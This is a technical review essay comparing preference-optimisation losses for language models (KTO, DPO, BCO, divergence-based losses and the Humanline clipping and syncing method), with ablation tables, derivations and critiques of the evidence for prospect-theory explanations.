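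KTO also worked with less data. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, it still beat DPO after the experimenters discarded 90% of the good answers. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, using only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data and left no pairs. KTO's win rate was then 63.1%, compared with 65.2% when it used all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were about 3.6 points, so these results are stronger evidence that KTO doesn't depend on pairs hidden in the data than that it beats DPO.

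Human raters saw a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons per model, they preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. GPT-4 preferred KTO's answers 65.2% of the time and DPO's 60.0% of the time, which didn't differ significantly.

### What happened when parts were removed

The ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, started from Zephyr-SFT, which is Mistral-7B after SFT. Each variant trained for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with AI-generated ratings. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

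| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, baseline fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
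| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

The concave variant replaces $\sigma$ with $\log \sigma$, the function in DPO. It still learns from single answers and keeps KTO's baseline, but its scores are close to DPO's on every benchmark in the table. In this experiment, KTO's advantage over DPO therefore comes almost entirely from the S-shape, and learning from single answers contributes little. The S-shape also seems to account for KTO's worse result on TydiQA, where the concave variant matches DPO and SFT. Both versions of KTO are human-aware losses, so that property can't explain why their scores differ.

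Removing the baseline lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by only about four points. The linear variant's collapse on BBH is harder to interpret, because the same model beat DPO on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. BBH requires the final answer to match exactly after several steps of written reasoning, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the expected form rather than lost the ability to reason.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the modified versions of KTO significantly worse, but they give a single score for each, with no error bars. Every GSM8K score is a whole or half percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. The standard error of one score would then be about 3.5 points, and that of a difference between two independent scores about 5. The four-point drop without the baseline could therefore easily be chance. The 11-point drop with the concave function is more convincing,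 though the standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs. MMLU scores barely differ, ranging from 57.3 to 58.6 among the variants that keep the reference model.

Uneven tuning also weakens the comparison. The experimenters tried several weights for the variant without a reference model and chose 1.75 for good answers, but the concave and linear variants appear to have used the settings that suited standard KTO. Yet at the start of training, the concave function gives each answer twice the gradient weight that the S-shaped function does, and the linear function gives it four times as much. Modern optimisers cancel much of a constant difference in scale, but these differences change during training. Searching over beta and the learning rate separately for each variant, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did for whole losses, would show how much of the drop comes from the function's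 shape.

### Loss aversion

In Tversky and Kahneman's data, losses weighed 2.25 times as much as gains. KTO's default weights are both 1, so its value function is symmetric around the baseline and has no loss aversion.

For data with $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{4}{3}$$

This range gives good answers as much total weight as bad ones, or slightly more. Human loss aversion would put the good-to-bad ratio at about 0.44. In the experiment that discarded 90% of the good answers, each remaining one had a weight of 13.33, so the weights mostly balanced the two classes. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* similarly sets the weights in its KTO-like loss for control tasks from the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and an adjustable ratio, although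 it presents them as reflecting loss aversion.

The ablations include a direct test. UltraFeedback supplied equal numbers of good and bad answers, and the weight on bad answers stayed at 1:

| Weight on good answers | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.0 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| BBH | 30.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 32.8 | 32.1 |

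A weight of 0.5, the closest to human loss aversion, lowered the BBH score by 22 points, although the HumanEval score rose slightly. Reasoning performance was best without loss aversion.

Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding harm matters most. They suggest that giving more total weight to bad answers may work better for these tasks, especially if the "good" answers are only the less toxic answers in preference pairs and should also be avoided. This practical reason for unequal weights would apply even if people weren't loss-averse.

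KTO's weighting also differs from loss aversion because it gives extra weight to answers labeled bad, whichever side of the baseline they are on, while prospect theory gives it to outcomes below the reference point. The two coincide only if training ends with every good answer above the baseline and every bad answer below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a weighting closer to prospect theory, in which a good answer would get a higher weight while it is below the baseline, but leave it for future work.

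### Saturation and mislabelled answers

KTO's loss curve is S-shaped and flat at both ends, so KTO makes only small updates for answers far from the baseline in either direction. DPO's curve is flat only at one end. The table compares the gradient weights, leaving out the factor of beta that both losses share. The input is the scaled margin for DPO and the scaled distance from the baseline for KTO, where negative numbers mean the answer is on the wrong side.

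| Scaled input | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| KTO | 0.007 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
| KTO, linear value function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks badly, so a mislabeled pair of this kind has a large effect on training. KTO gives almost no weight to answers the model scores very inaccurately, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes it harder for the model to learn from difficult answers that are labeled correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore underfit complex data, and suggest lowering beta and training for more epochs. They recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier data.

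This filter can't work at the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model. Every answer is then at zero and has the same weight, whether its label is right or wrong. With a beta of 0.1, a good answer reaches −5 only after its log-probability has fallen 50 nats below the baseline. For a 200-token answer and a baseline of zero, that makes each token about 22% less likely on average. Training on other examples would have to lower the answer's probability that far while training on its own label raised it.

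#### Symmetric losses

The flat ends of the curve have a statistical explanation that doesn't involve human psychology. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(t) + \ell(-t)$ is the same number $K$ for every $t$. Suppose that annotators flip each label with probability $\epsilon$. The expected loss is then

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(t) + \epsilon\,\ell(-t) = (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\ell(t) + \epsilon K$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The noise weakens the training signal but doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the signal is a fifth as strong.

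This is an established result in classification, which Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry studied for deep networks in 2017. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to preference pairs. One of the paper's symmetric losses is the sigmoid loss, $1 - \sigma(t)$, which is symmetric because $1 - \sigma(t)$ and $1 - \sigma(-t)$ always add up to 1. Default KTO applies the same function to single answers.

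Although the logistic loss isn't symmetric, a model trained with it on noisy labels would still rank every pair correctly, with a smaller margin, if it could fit each pair independently. With a symmetric loss, the noise doesn't change how all possible models rank by expected loss. This guarantee matters when a model has to get some pairs wrong to get others right.

To test this, Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, after reversing a known share of the labels. DPO and the sigmoid version used the same pairs and reference model, and both used a beta of 0.1. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge helpfulness against a comparison answer.

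| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic HH, sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid loss | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

When the experimenters reversed 20% of the labels, the sigmoid loss's lead grew from 1.3 to 2.6 points on Anthropic HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Reversing more labels hardly changed the lead. This comparison is better evidence for the S-shape than KTO's ablations, because the two losses differ only in the function applied to the margin. The lead before any reversal could reflect errors already in the datasets or an advantage unrelated to label errors. The scores are averages over ten rounds of generating answers, so they don't capture variation between training runs, and the shared beta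 may have suited one loss better.

A symmetric loss can still perform poorly, as the linear loss, $1 - t$, shows. In a simpler test, Nishimori and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With clean labels, accuracy was 77.7% for the linear loss, 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 61.6%, 58.3% and 68.8%. Moderate noise hardly affected the linear loss, but its accuracy was lower to begin with. The sigmoid loss, which is bounded as well as symmetric, did well throughout. KTO's linear variant has the same symmetry as standard KTO, so its collapse on BBH also suggests that a bound matters.

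The theory assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of error on every pair, but annotators mislabel pairs of similar answers more often than pairs of very different ones. Although the proof covers some one-sided errors, such as a tendency to favour one model's answers, that part relies on the label reversing when the two answers in a pair are swapped. KTO uses single answers, which can't be swapped, so that part doesn't carry over directly.

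### When annotators disagree

Ethayarajh and colleagues also analyse a prompt with two possible answers and contradictory labels. A share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefers answer $a$, and the rest prefer answer $b$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}$$

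With a 60/40 split, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5. If beta is 1, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5, so the policy still favours $b$ if the reference model favours it by more than 1.5 to 1. At the usual beta of 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the policy still favours $b$ only if the reference model favours it by more than 58 to 1. A ratio of 58 to 1 is a log-probability difference of about 4 nats, which is small for answers of several hundred tokens.

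KTO's default update raises the odds of $a$ at every point in training. The theorem as published was that the optimal KTO policy always produces the majority's answer, but the current version is only that each update moves the policy toward that answer.

DPO also raises the odds of $a$ when it starts from the reference model, which weakens the contrast. If that model favours $b$ by 100 to 1, DPO with a beta of 0.1 reduces the ratio to about 1.7 to 1 and then stops, because the margin matches the 60/40 split. KTO has no such stopping point, although its updates shrink as the answers move away from the baseline. DPO's behaviour follows from the KL penalty when the evidence is weak. Whether KTO's behaviour is better depends on whether the 40% made mistakes or have different tastes. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

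The proof for KTO requires equal weights, and human loss aversion can reverse its conclusion. Suppose bad labels count 2.25 times as much as good ones, as they would at the human level of loss aversion. If 60% of annotators find answer $a$ good and 40% find it bad, its net weight is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 2.25 = -0.3$, so its labels push its probability down. For the other answer, $b$, the percentages are reversed and the net weight is $0.4 - 0.6 \times 2.25 = -0.95$. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both fall. If the reference model favours $b$ by more than about 3.2 to 1, the first update makes $b$ even more likely. With these weights, KTO can push down a good answer once 31% of its labels are wrong, compared with 50% under equal weights. KTO uses equal weights by default, which favours noise tolerance over matching human loss aversion.

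Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from a separate theorem that a model can fit preferences perfectly without maximising human value. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry preferences or the optimal policy, but it changes each answer's value on the S-shaped curve. They suggest this may explain why human raters saw a larger gap between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. The theorem requires the reference point to stay fixed when the rewards change. If the reference point is an average of those rewards, as in KTO's definition, it moves by the same constant and each answer's value stays the same.

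### A derivation from binary classification

Losses much like KTO also follow from ordinary classification. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the implicit reward, $\beta r$, as the output of a classifier that decides whether an answer is good. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log \sigma(\beta r)$ for a good answer and $-\log \sigma(-\beta r)$ for a bad one. For any pair, the sum of the two is larger than the DPO loss, because

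$$(1 + e^{-u})(1 + e^{-w}) = 1 + e^{-(u+w)} + e^{-u} + e^{-w} > 1 + e^{-(u+w)}$$

where $u$ is the implicit reward of the good answer and $w$ is minus that of the bad one. Taking logarithms gives the cross-entropy on the left and the DPO loss on the right. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss.

The cross-entropy is a loose upper bound on the DPO loss at the start of training, when it is 1.39 and the DPO loss is 0.69. BCO tightens the bound by subtracting a shift $\delta$ from every reward. For a single pair, the bound is tightest when $\delta$ is the average of the two rewards. The cross-entropy then equals $-2\log\sigma(\beta m/2)$, which is twice the DPO loss with $\beta$ halved. BCO's data isn't paired, so it uses a running average of the rewards over all good and bad answers. The shift occupies the same place in the loss as KTO's baseline, but it is justified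 by tightening the bound rather than by how people perceive gains and losses.

KTO's concave variant and BCO both use $\log \sigma$ on single answers and differ mainly in the baseline. Yet Ethayarajh and colleagues found the concave variant much worse than standard KTO, while Jung and colleagues found that BCO's shifted cross-entropy performed about as well as DPO or better. On Anthropic HH, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement over SFT. The conflicting results could come from the groups' different models, datasets and tests, but they could also come from the baseline.

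*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits BCO's shift with preserving informative gradients. To see how it could, suppose training has made both good and bad answers less likely, with scaled log-ratios of −3 for good answers and −6 for bad ones. If KTO's baseline is at its minimum of zero, the gradient weights are 0.045 for good answers and 0.002 for bad ones, so learning has almost stopped. BCO's shift is −4.5, which makes both weights 0.18. A concave curve may therefore behave very differently with KTO's baseline than with BCO's shift. Training all four combinations of curve and baseline on the same data would show which part matters.

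The classification account also led to a prediction that doesn't follow from prospect theory. The link with DPO holds only if good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, its good answers will come mostly from writing prompts and its bad ones mostly from coding prompts. Jung and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to bad answers whose prompts resemble those of the good answers. When only a quarter of the prompts in the training data had both a good and a bad answer, KTO and uncorrected BCO fell below the SFT model on one of two tasks, while corrected BCO stayed above it. In another test, with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 12.2% with plain cross-entropy to 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the correction and 16.2% with both. KTO's success after 90% of its good answers were discarded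 doesn't contradict this, because discarding answers at random leaves the mix of prompts roughly unchanged.

### A derivation from divergence estimation

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats good and bad answers as samples from two probability distributions and shows that common preference losses estimate how far apart these distributions are. In their analysis, KTO estimates the total variation distance and BCO estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

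The match for KTO is easy to see with equal weights and a fixed baseline. The average loss on good answers plus the average loss on bad answers is

$$1 - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\sigma(t)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\sigma(t)]\Big)$$

The total variation distance is the largest value that the difference in brackets can take when $\sigma(t)$ may be any function between 0 and 1. The function must be 1 wherever an answer is more common among the good ones and 0 wherever it is more common among the bad ones to reach that value. An answer with a 60/40 split between good and bad labels gets the same target as one with a 99/1 split, so KTO has no stopping point when annotators disagree. BCO's ideal classifier would instead assign these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99.

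If the divergence determined how well a loss works, two losses for the same divergence should perform alike. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, where they trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of compliant answers and refusals, using several existing losses and new ones derived from particular divergences. The robustness score below averages four measures, including resistance to two sets of attacks.

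| Loss | Divergence | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Its own | 37.5 | 27.6 |
| KTO | Total variation | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| New total variation loss | Total variation | 69.3 | 57.4 |
| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| New Jensen-Shannon loss | Jensen-Shannon | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| New Pearson loss | Pearson chi-squared | 84.0 | 60.9 |

The two Jensen-Shannon losses scored similarly, but the two total variation losses were at least 20 points apart. Apart from a constant factor, the new total variation loss is KTO with equal weights and no baseline. Removing the baseline was therefore associated with a large gain in safety here, and with a small drop in reasoning in the ablations on Zephyr-SFT. The size of the gap is uncertain because neither experiment has error bars for these scores, and Haldar, Mei and colleagues used standard settings from earlier work. The gap still suggests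 that the KL baseline isn't generally beneficial.

The Pearson loss did best on the larger model although it has no S-shape. With $t$ as the scaled log-ratio, the loss is $-t$ for a good answer and $t + t^2/4$ for a bad one. The good side is a straight line, as in KTO's linear variant. The bad side has a minimum at $t = -2$, so training stops pushing a bad answer down there, while the linear variant has no such limit. This difference may matter more than the loss's shape on the good side, because a good answer's probability can't rise above 1, but a bad answer's log-probability can fall without limit.

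### Telling the explanations apart

If noise tolerance explains the advantage of the S-shape, the advantage should disappear when the labels are reliable, for example on mathematics problems where a program marks each answer. It should return when the experimenter reverses some labels. If the advantage instead comes from a limit on how far training lowers the probability of bad answers, it should remain when the labels are reliable, and a concave loss with such a limit should do equally well.

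Testing whether prospect theory explains KTO's success requires human participants. Researchers could measure the value function and reference point that two groups of readers use to judge text, build a loss for each group, and train a model with each loss, keeping the labels and all other settings the same. If the explanation is right, each group should prefer the model trained with its own loss.

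## Perceived probability as an explanation of clipping and online training

KTO models how people value outcomes but leaves out the other half of prospect theory, which describes how people perceive probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds this half and uses it to explain two facts about training. Losses usually work better online, when the model keeps writing new answers to learn from, than offline, on a fixed dataset. PPO also works better with clipping, which stops it from adjusting tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot. Liu and colleagues argue that online training and clipping both bring training closer to how people perceive what a model is likely to write.

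### How people weight probabilities

In prospect theory, people act on a distorted version of each probability. Tversky and Kahneman described the distortion with a capacity function, which turns an objective probability $a$ into a perceived one:

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, there is no distortion. The median estimate of $\gamma$ for gains was 0.61. For a 10% chance, $0.1^{0.61}$ is 0.246 and $0.9^{0.61}$ is 0.938. Their sum raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.318. Dividing 0.246 by 1.318 gives 0.19, so a 10% chance feels like about 19%.

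| Objective probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability | 5.5% | 19% | 42% | 71% | 91% |

The value function alone predicts about \$45 for a 50% chance of winning \$100. The curve gives that chance a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5, which lowers the prediction to about \$37, close to the median student's \$36.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the function applies to the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of paying \$100 and a 60% chance of paying \$50. The chance of winning at least \$50 is 80%, which feels like 61%, and the chance of winning \$100 feels like 26%. The \$50 prize gets the difference between these two perceived chances, 35%. People therefore give too much weight to the best outcome and too little to the middle one. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains that the theory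 uses cumulative probabilities so that it does not favour a gamble with a worse chance of reaching every amount.

Dozens of studies have reproduced the risk patterns behind this curve, according to the research blog Data Colada, but economists disagree about what causes these patterns. Oprea, an economist at Santa Barbara, attributes them to the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth, and has defended this view against critics who think many participants in the experiment were confused. If Oprea is right, we have little reason to expect the same curve when someone reads an answer from a language model, because the reader isn't pricing a gamble.

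### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO samples a batch of answers and then makes several updates with it, so after the first update the policy is no longer the model that wrote the answers. The ratio $q$ in the PPO-Clip loss, a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling, corrects for this. Because of the clipping, a token with advantage $A$ contributes to the gradient only if

$$A > 0 \text{ and } q \le 1+\epsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A < 0 \text{ and } q \ge 1-\epsilon$$

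Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token from a good answer had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. Once training raises the probability above 0.12, the token stops contributing to the gradient. If updates for other tokens lower its probability to 0.05, it still contributes, because its own update would raise the probability again.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the same rule but calculates the advantage with less compute. PPO trains a separate network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

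Clipping becomes more important as the data age. *BAPO* (2025) describes GRPO experiments in which staler answers led to more clipped tokens, less varied output and less stable training.

### From perception to clipping

Liu and colleagues treat an answer's log-ratio as the outcome $z$, as KTO does, and define its usefulness to people as the sum of $\omega(z)\,v(z)$ over possible answers. Here $v$ is the value function and $\omega$ is the perceived probability. A developer can't compute this sum and has to estimate it from a sample of answers. If the sample comes from a distribution $Q$, the error is at most

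$$\|v\|_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)}$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest size that $v$ can reach. The bound is smallest when the training answers follow the distribution that people perceive.

The perceived-probability explanation of online training adds the assumption that people start from the policy's real probabilities and distort them as they do in decisions about money. Samples from the current policy, called on-policy data, then roughly follow the perceived distribution. Answers from a weaker model tend to have lower log-ratios than people expect from the policy, while answers from a stronger model tend to have higher ones.

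Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove on-policy data come closer to human perception, but their bound applies to any $Q$ and doesn't show which $Q$ is closer. They support that step with an illustrative graph and a verbal argument. There are also easy counterexamples. If a policy writes an excellent answer 10% of the time and people perceive this as 19%, a fixed dataset with 19% excellent answers matches their perception better than the policy's own samples. Liu and colleagues accept that on-policy data aren't ideal, so they also want to add the perceptual distortion itself.

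To add it, they use rejection sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and discards some of them so that the rest follow another. They assume that an answer is long and that very few possible answers are more extreme. Its perceived probability is then about $p^\gamma$, which is a product over tokens, so the method can accept or reject one token at a time. It rejects a token if

$$\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} < M\,U^{1/\gamma}$$

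where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $M$ is a constant at least as large as any ratio.

This rule partly corrects for the difference between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but it doesn't add the intended bias towards rare tokens. It keeps a token with a probability proportional to $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\gamma$. Since the candidates come from the reference model, the surviving tokens follow $\pi^\gamma \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\gamma}$ (rescaled to sum to one), not $\pi^\gamma$. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% under both models. Human-like weights would raise the rarer token to about 21%, but the rule leaves it at 10% because the ratio is 1 for both tokens.

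In the last step, Liu and colleagues connect the rule to clipping by adding a matching test for the inverse ratio and drawing the random thresholds from more general beta distributions, with two adjustable parameters each. As these parameters go to infinity, each threshold converges to a fixed number, so the method keeps exactly the tokens whose ratios lie between two limits. When the limits are $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, this is the clipped term in PPO and GRPO.

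The theorem is correct, but it is little evidence about perception. The parameter that represents human bias lies between 0 and 1 for people, but in the theorem it goes to infinity. The clipping limits can also be almost any numbers, so the same argument would justify clipping for readers who perceive probabilities perfectly. Clipping even seems to work against the human bias. People overweight extreme outcomes, which in this theory are tokens with extreme log-ratios, and clipping removes such tokens from the gradient. Training with the random version of the rule at several values of $\gamma$, rejecting the same share of tokens each time, would show whether the human value has any advantage.

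### The humanline method

Liu and colleagues turn the theory into two changes that apply to any loss with a reference model. They call the results humanline variants.

The first change is syncing, in which the training program copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $k$ steps. The rationale is that people's standards change as the model improves. The program copies the weights after computing the gradient but before updating the policy, so the reference is always at least one update behind.

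The second change clips each token's log-ratio before it enters the loss, usually to between −1.5 and 1.5. A token therefore stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.22 times or rises above 4.48 times its reference value. GRPO's own clipping still applies afterwards. SimPO can't have a humanline variant because it has no reference model.

When the reference is synced with the policy at every step, the margin in a loss like DPO measures only the last update's effect on the pair, rather than the total change over training. That effect should usually be small. With a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 2, DPO's gradient weight is still 0.45, so updates on the pair stay near full strength, whereas with a fixed reference they would weaken as the policy learned the pair. The shape of the loss also matters less, because nearly all the inputs are close to zero. The nearly constant weight may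 explain some of the instability that Liu and colleagues report, since Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate when DPO's weight was missing.

### Results on instructions and mathematics

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The offline runs used 10,000 existing preference pairs. In an online round of 1,024 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a pair. The same reward model had scored the offline answers. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.

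| Win rate (%) | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, length-controlled | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO, length-controlled | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO, length-controlled | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| KTO, raw | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| DPO, raw | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, raw | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 21.6 |

The length-controlled win rate of online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of offline training, and the humanline variants closed this gap without new answers. On raw win rates, however, humanline KTO closed only about a tenth of the gap and humanline DPO about three fifths. Humanline KTO wrote the shortest answers, averaging 1,407 characters against 1,744 for online KTO, so its result depends heavily on the length correction.

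A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, showed a similar pattern with DPO. The humanline variant had a length-controlled win rate of 67.5%, compared with 66.5% for online training, but its raw win rate was only 61.4%, compared with 74.2% for online training. Humanline DPO matched online training on the length-controlled measure only when the offline answers came from Gemma-2-9B, and it reached 56.3% with answers from Llama-3-8B.

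Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using a program to check the answers. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when the policy generated a batch of answers 64 times as large every 64 steps instead of a new batch at every step. Humanline GRPO with the same delay did as well as online GRPO, and both reached 0.593 accuracy on MATH500. Each figure has a margin of 0.019, so a real difference of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The answers still came from recent versions of the policy, so this result applies to stale data rather than a fixed dataset.

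The practical attraction of humanline GRPO with offline data is its speed. On Llama, it took less than a sixth of the time of online GRPO, in a setup where sampling and training didn't overlap. Liu and colleagues left the speed claim out of the abstract when they published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026.

### Does perception explain the gains?

Most of the improvement came from syncing, and less came from clipping, the part of the method with the closest formal link to the probability curve. Without syncing, humanline training did about as badly as offline training, although syncing alone didn't close the whole gap. The choice of clipping limits hardly mattered. Across five ranges, humanline DPO had length-controlled win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points.

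Syncing also complicates the original comparison between online and offline training, because the online runs reset the reference model at the start of every round, about every 32 steps, while the offline runs never did. Some of the online advantage may therefore have come from a newer reference rather than newer answers. The source of the offline answers had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO had a win rate of 18.1% with answers from another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 18.6% with answers from Gemma-2-9B. If a mismatch with the policy's own distribution were the main problem, the Llama answers should have worked better, at least early in training.

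Other evidence suggests that resetting the reference isn't enough. Humanline GRPO got steadily worse when it synced less often than every four steps, so a reset every 32 steps probably wouldn't make up for old answers. Liu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that syncs every 1,024 steps, after the policy update, and it did much worse. This comparison changed both the frequency and the timing of syncing. If a step means one update, a single pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 would have ended after about 313 steps, before the first sync.

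#### Objections and the authors' replies

Nobody has measured the probability curve on text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to text, but argue that measuring how people perceive the probability of so many possible outputs is intractable and that their main aim is better training. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an article based partly on an interview with Ethayarajh, describes perceived probability as only one possible explanation. The method's success can't substitute for measuring the curve, because the changes might work for other reasons.

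The mathematics result is the clearest sign that clipping and online training help for reasons other than perceived probability. A program marks each answer right or wrong, so a reader's perception of probability doesn't affect the reward. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning is still written in language, which is a human abstraction. But this doesn't explain why imitating a perceptual error would produce more correct answers. Clipping also predates its use on language. Schulman and colleagues, who introduced PPO in 2017, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where no person judged the outputs.

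The method also fails with some data. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of the answers to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, performance was significantly worse than with the rest. These answers had an average log-probability per token between −1.03 and −0.36, or typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%. They attribute the failure to more frequent clipping, which leaves less to learn from. Their explanation is plausible, but it limits the claim that the source of the data doesn't matter, because answers that already have a high probability under the model resemble on-policy data, whoever wrote them.

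#### Clipping as a limit on each update

A simpler explanation is that clipping keeps any one batch from moving the policy too far. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a GRPO-like update from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the current policy. The derivation makes no assumption about which model wrote the answers or how people perceive them. It implies that old data are usable as long as something limits each update.

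In tests on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the ratio $q$ from the gradient while keeping the clipping rule hardly changed the results, but removing the clipping as well made training collapse. Widening the allowed range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 made learning faster without making it unstable, except when all the answers came from the initial model. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that a range of 0 to 5 restored fast early learning on stale data, and traces later collapses to tokens from bad answers that had already become much less likely. The best range therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the age of the data, which is easier to explain if clipping controls updates than if it copies a stable human trait.

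Filtering tokens can also help when the method isn't based on a perceptual theory. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes a method that keeps stale tokens only if they still pass as samples from the current policy. The method accepted 80% to 95% of tokens and improved three algorithms at every level of staleness tested.

#### Syncing as a weaker tie to the starting model

Syncing needs a different explanation, because it loosens a limit. With a fixed reference, the policy pays for its total distance from the starting model. After a sync, it pays only for the distance travelled since then. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, work out the consequence for the RLHF objective. If training reaches the optimum before each sync, then after $T$ rounds the policy is

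$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

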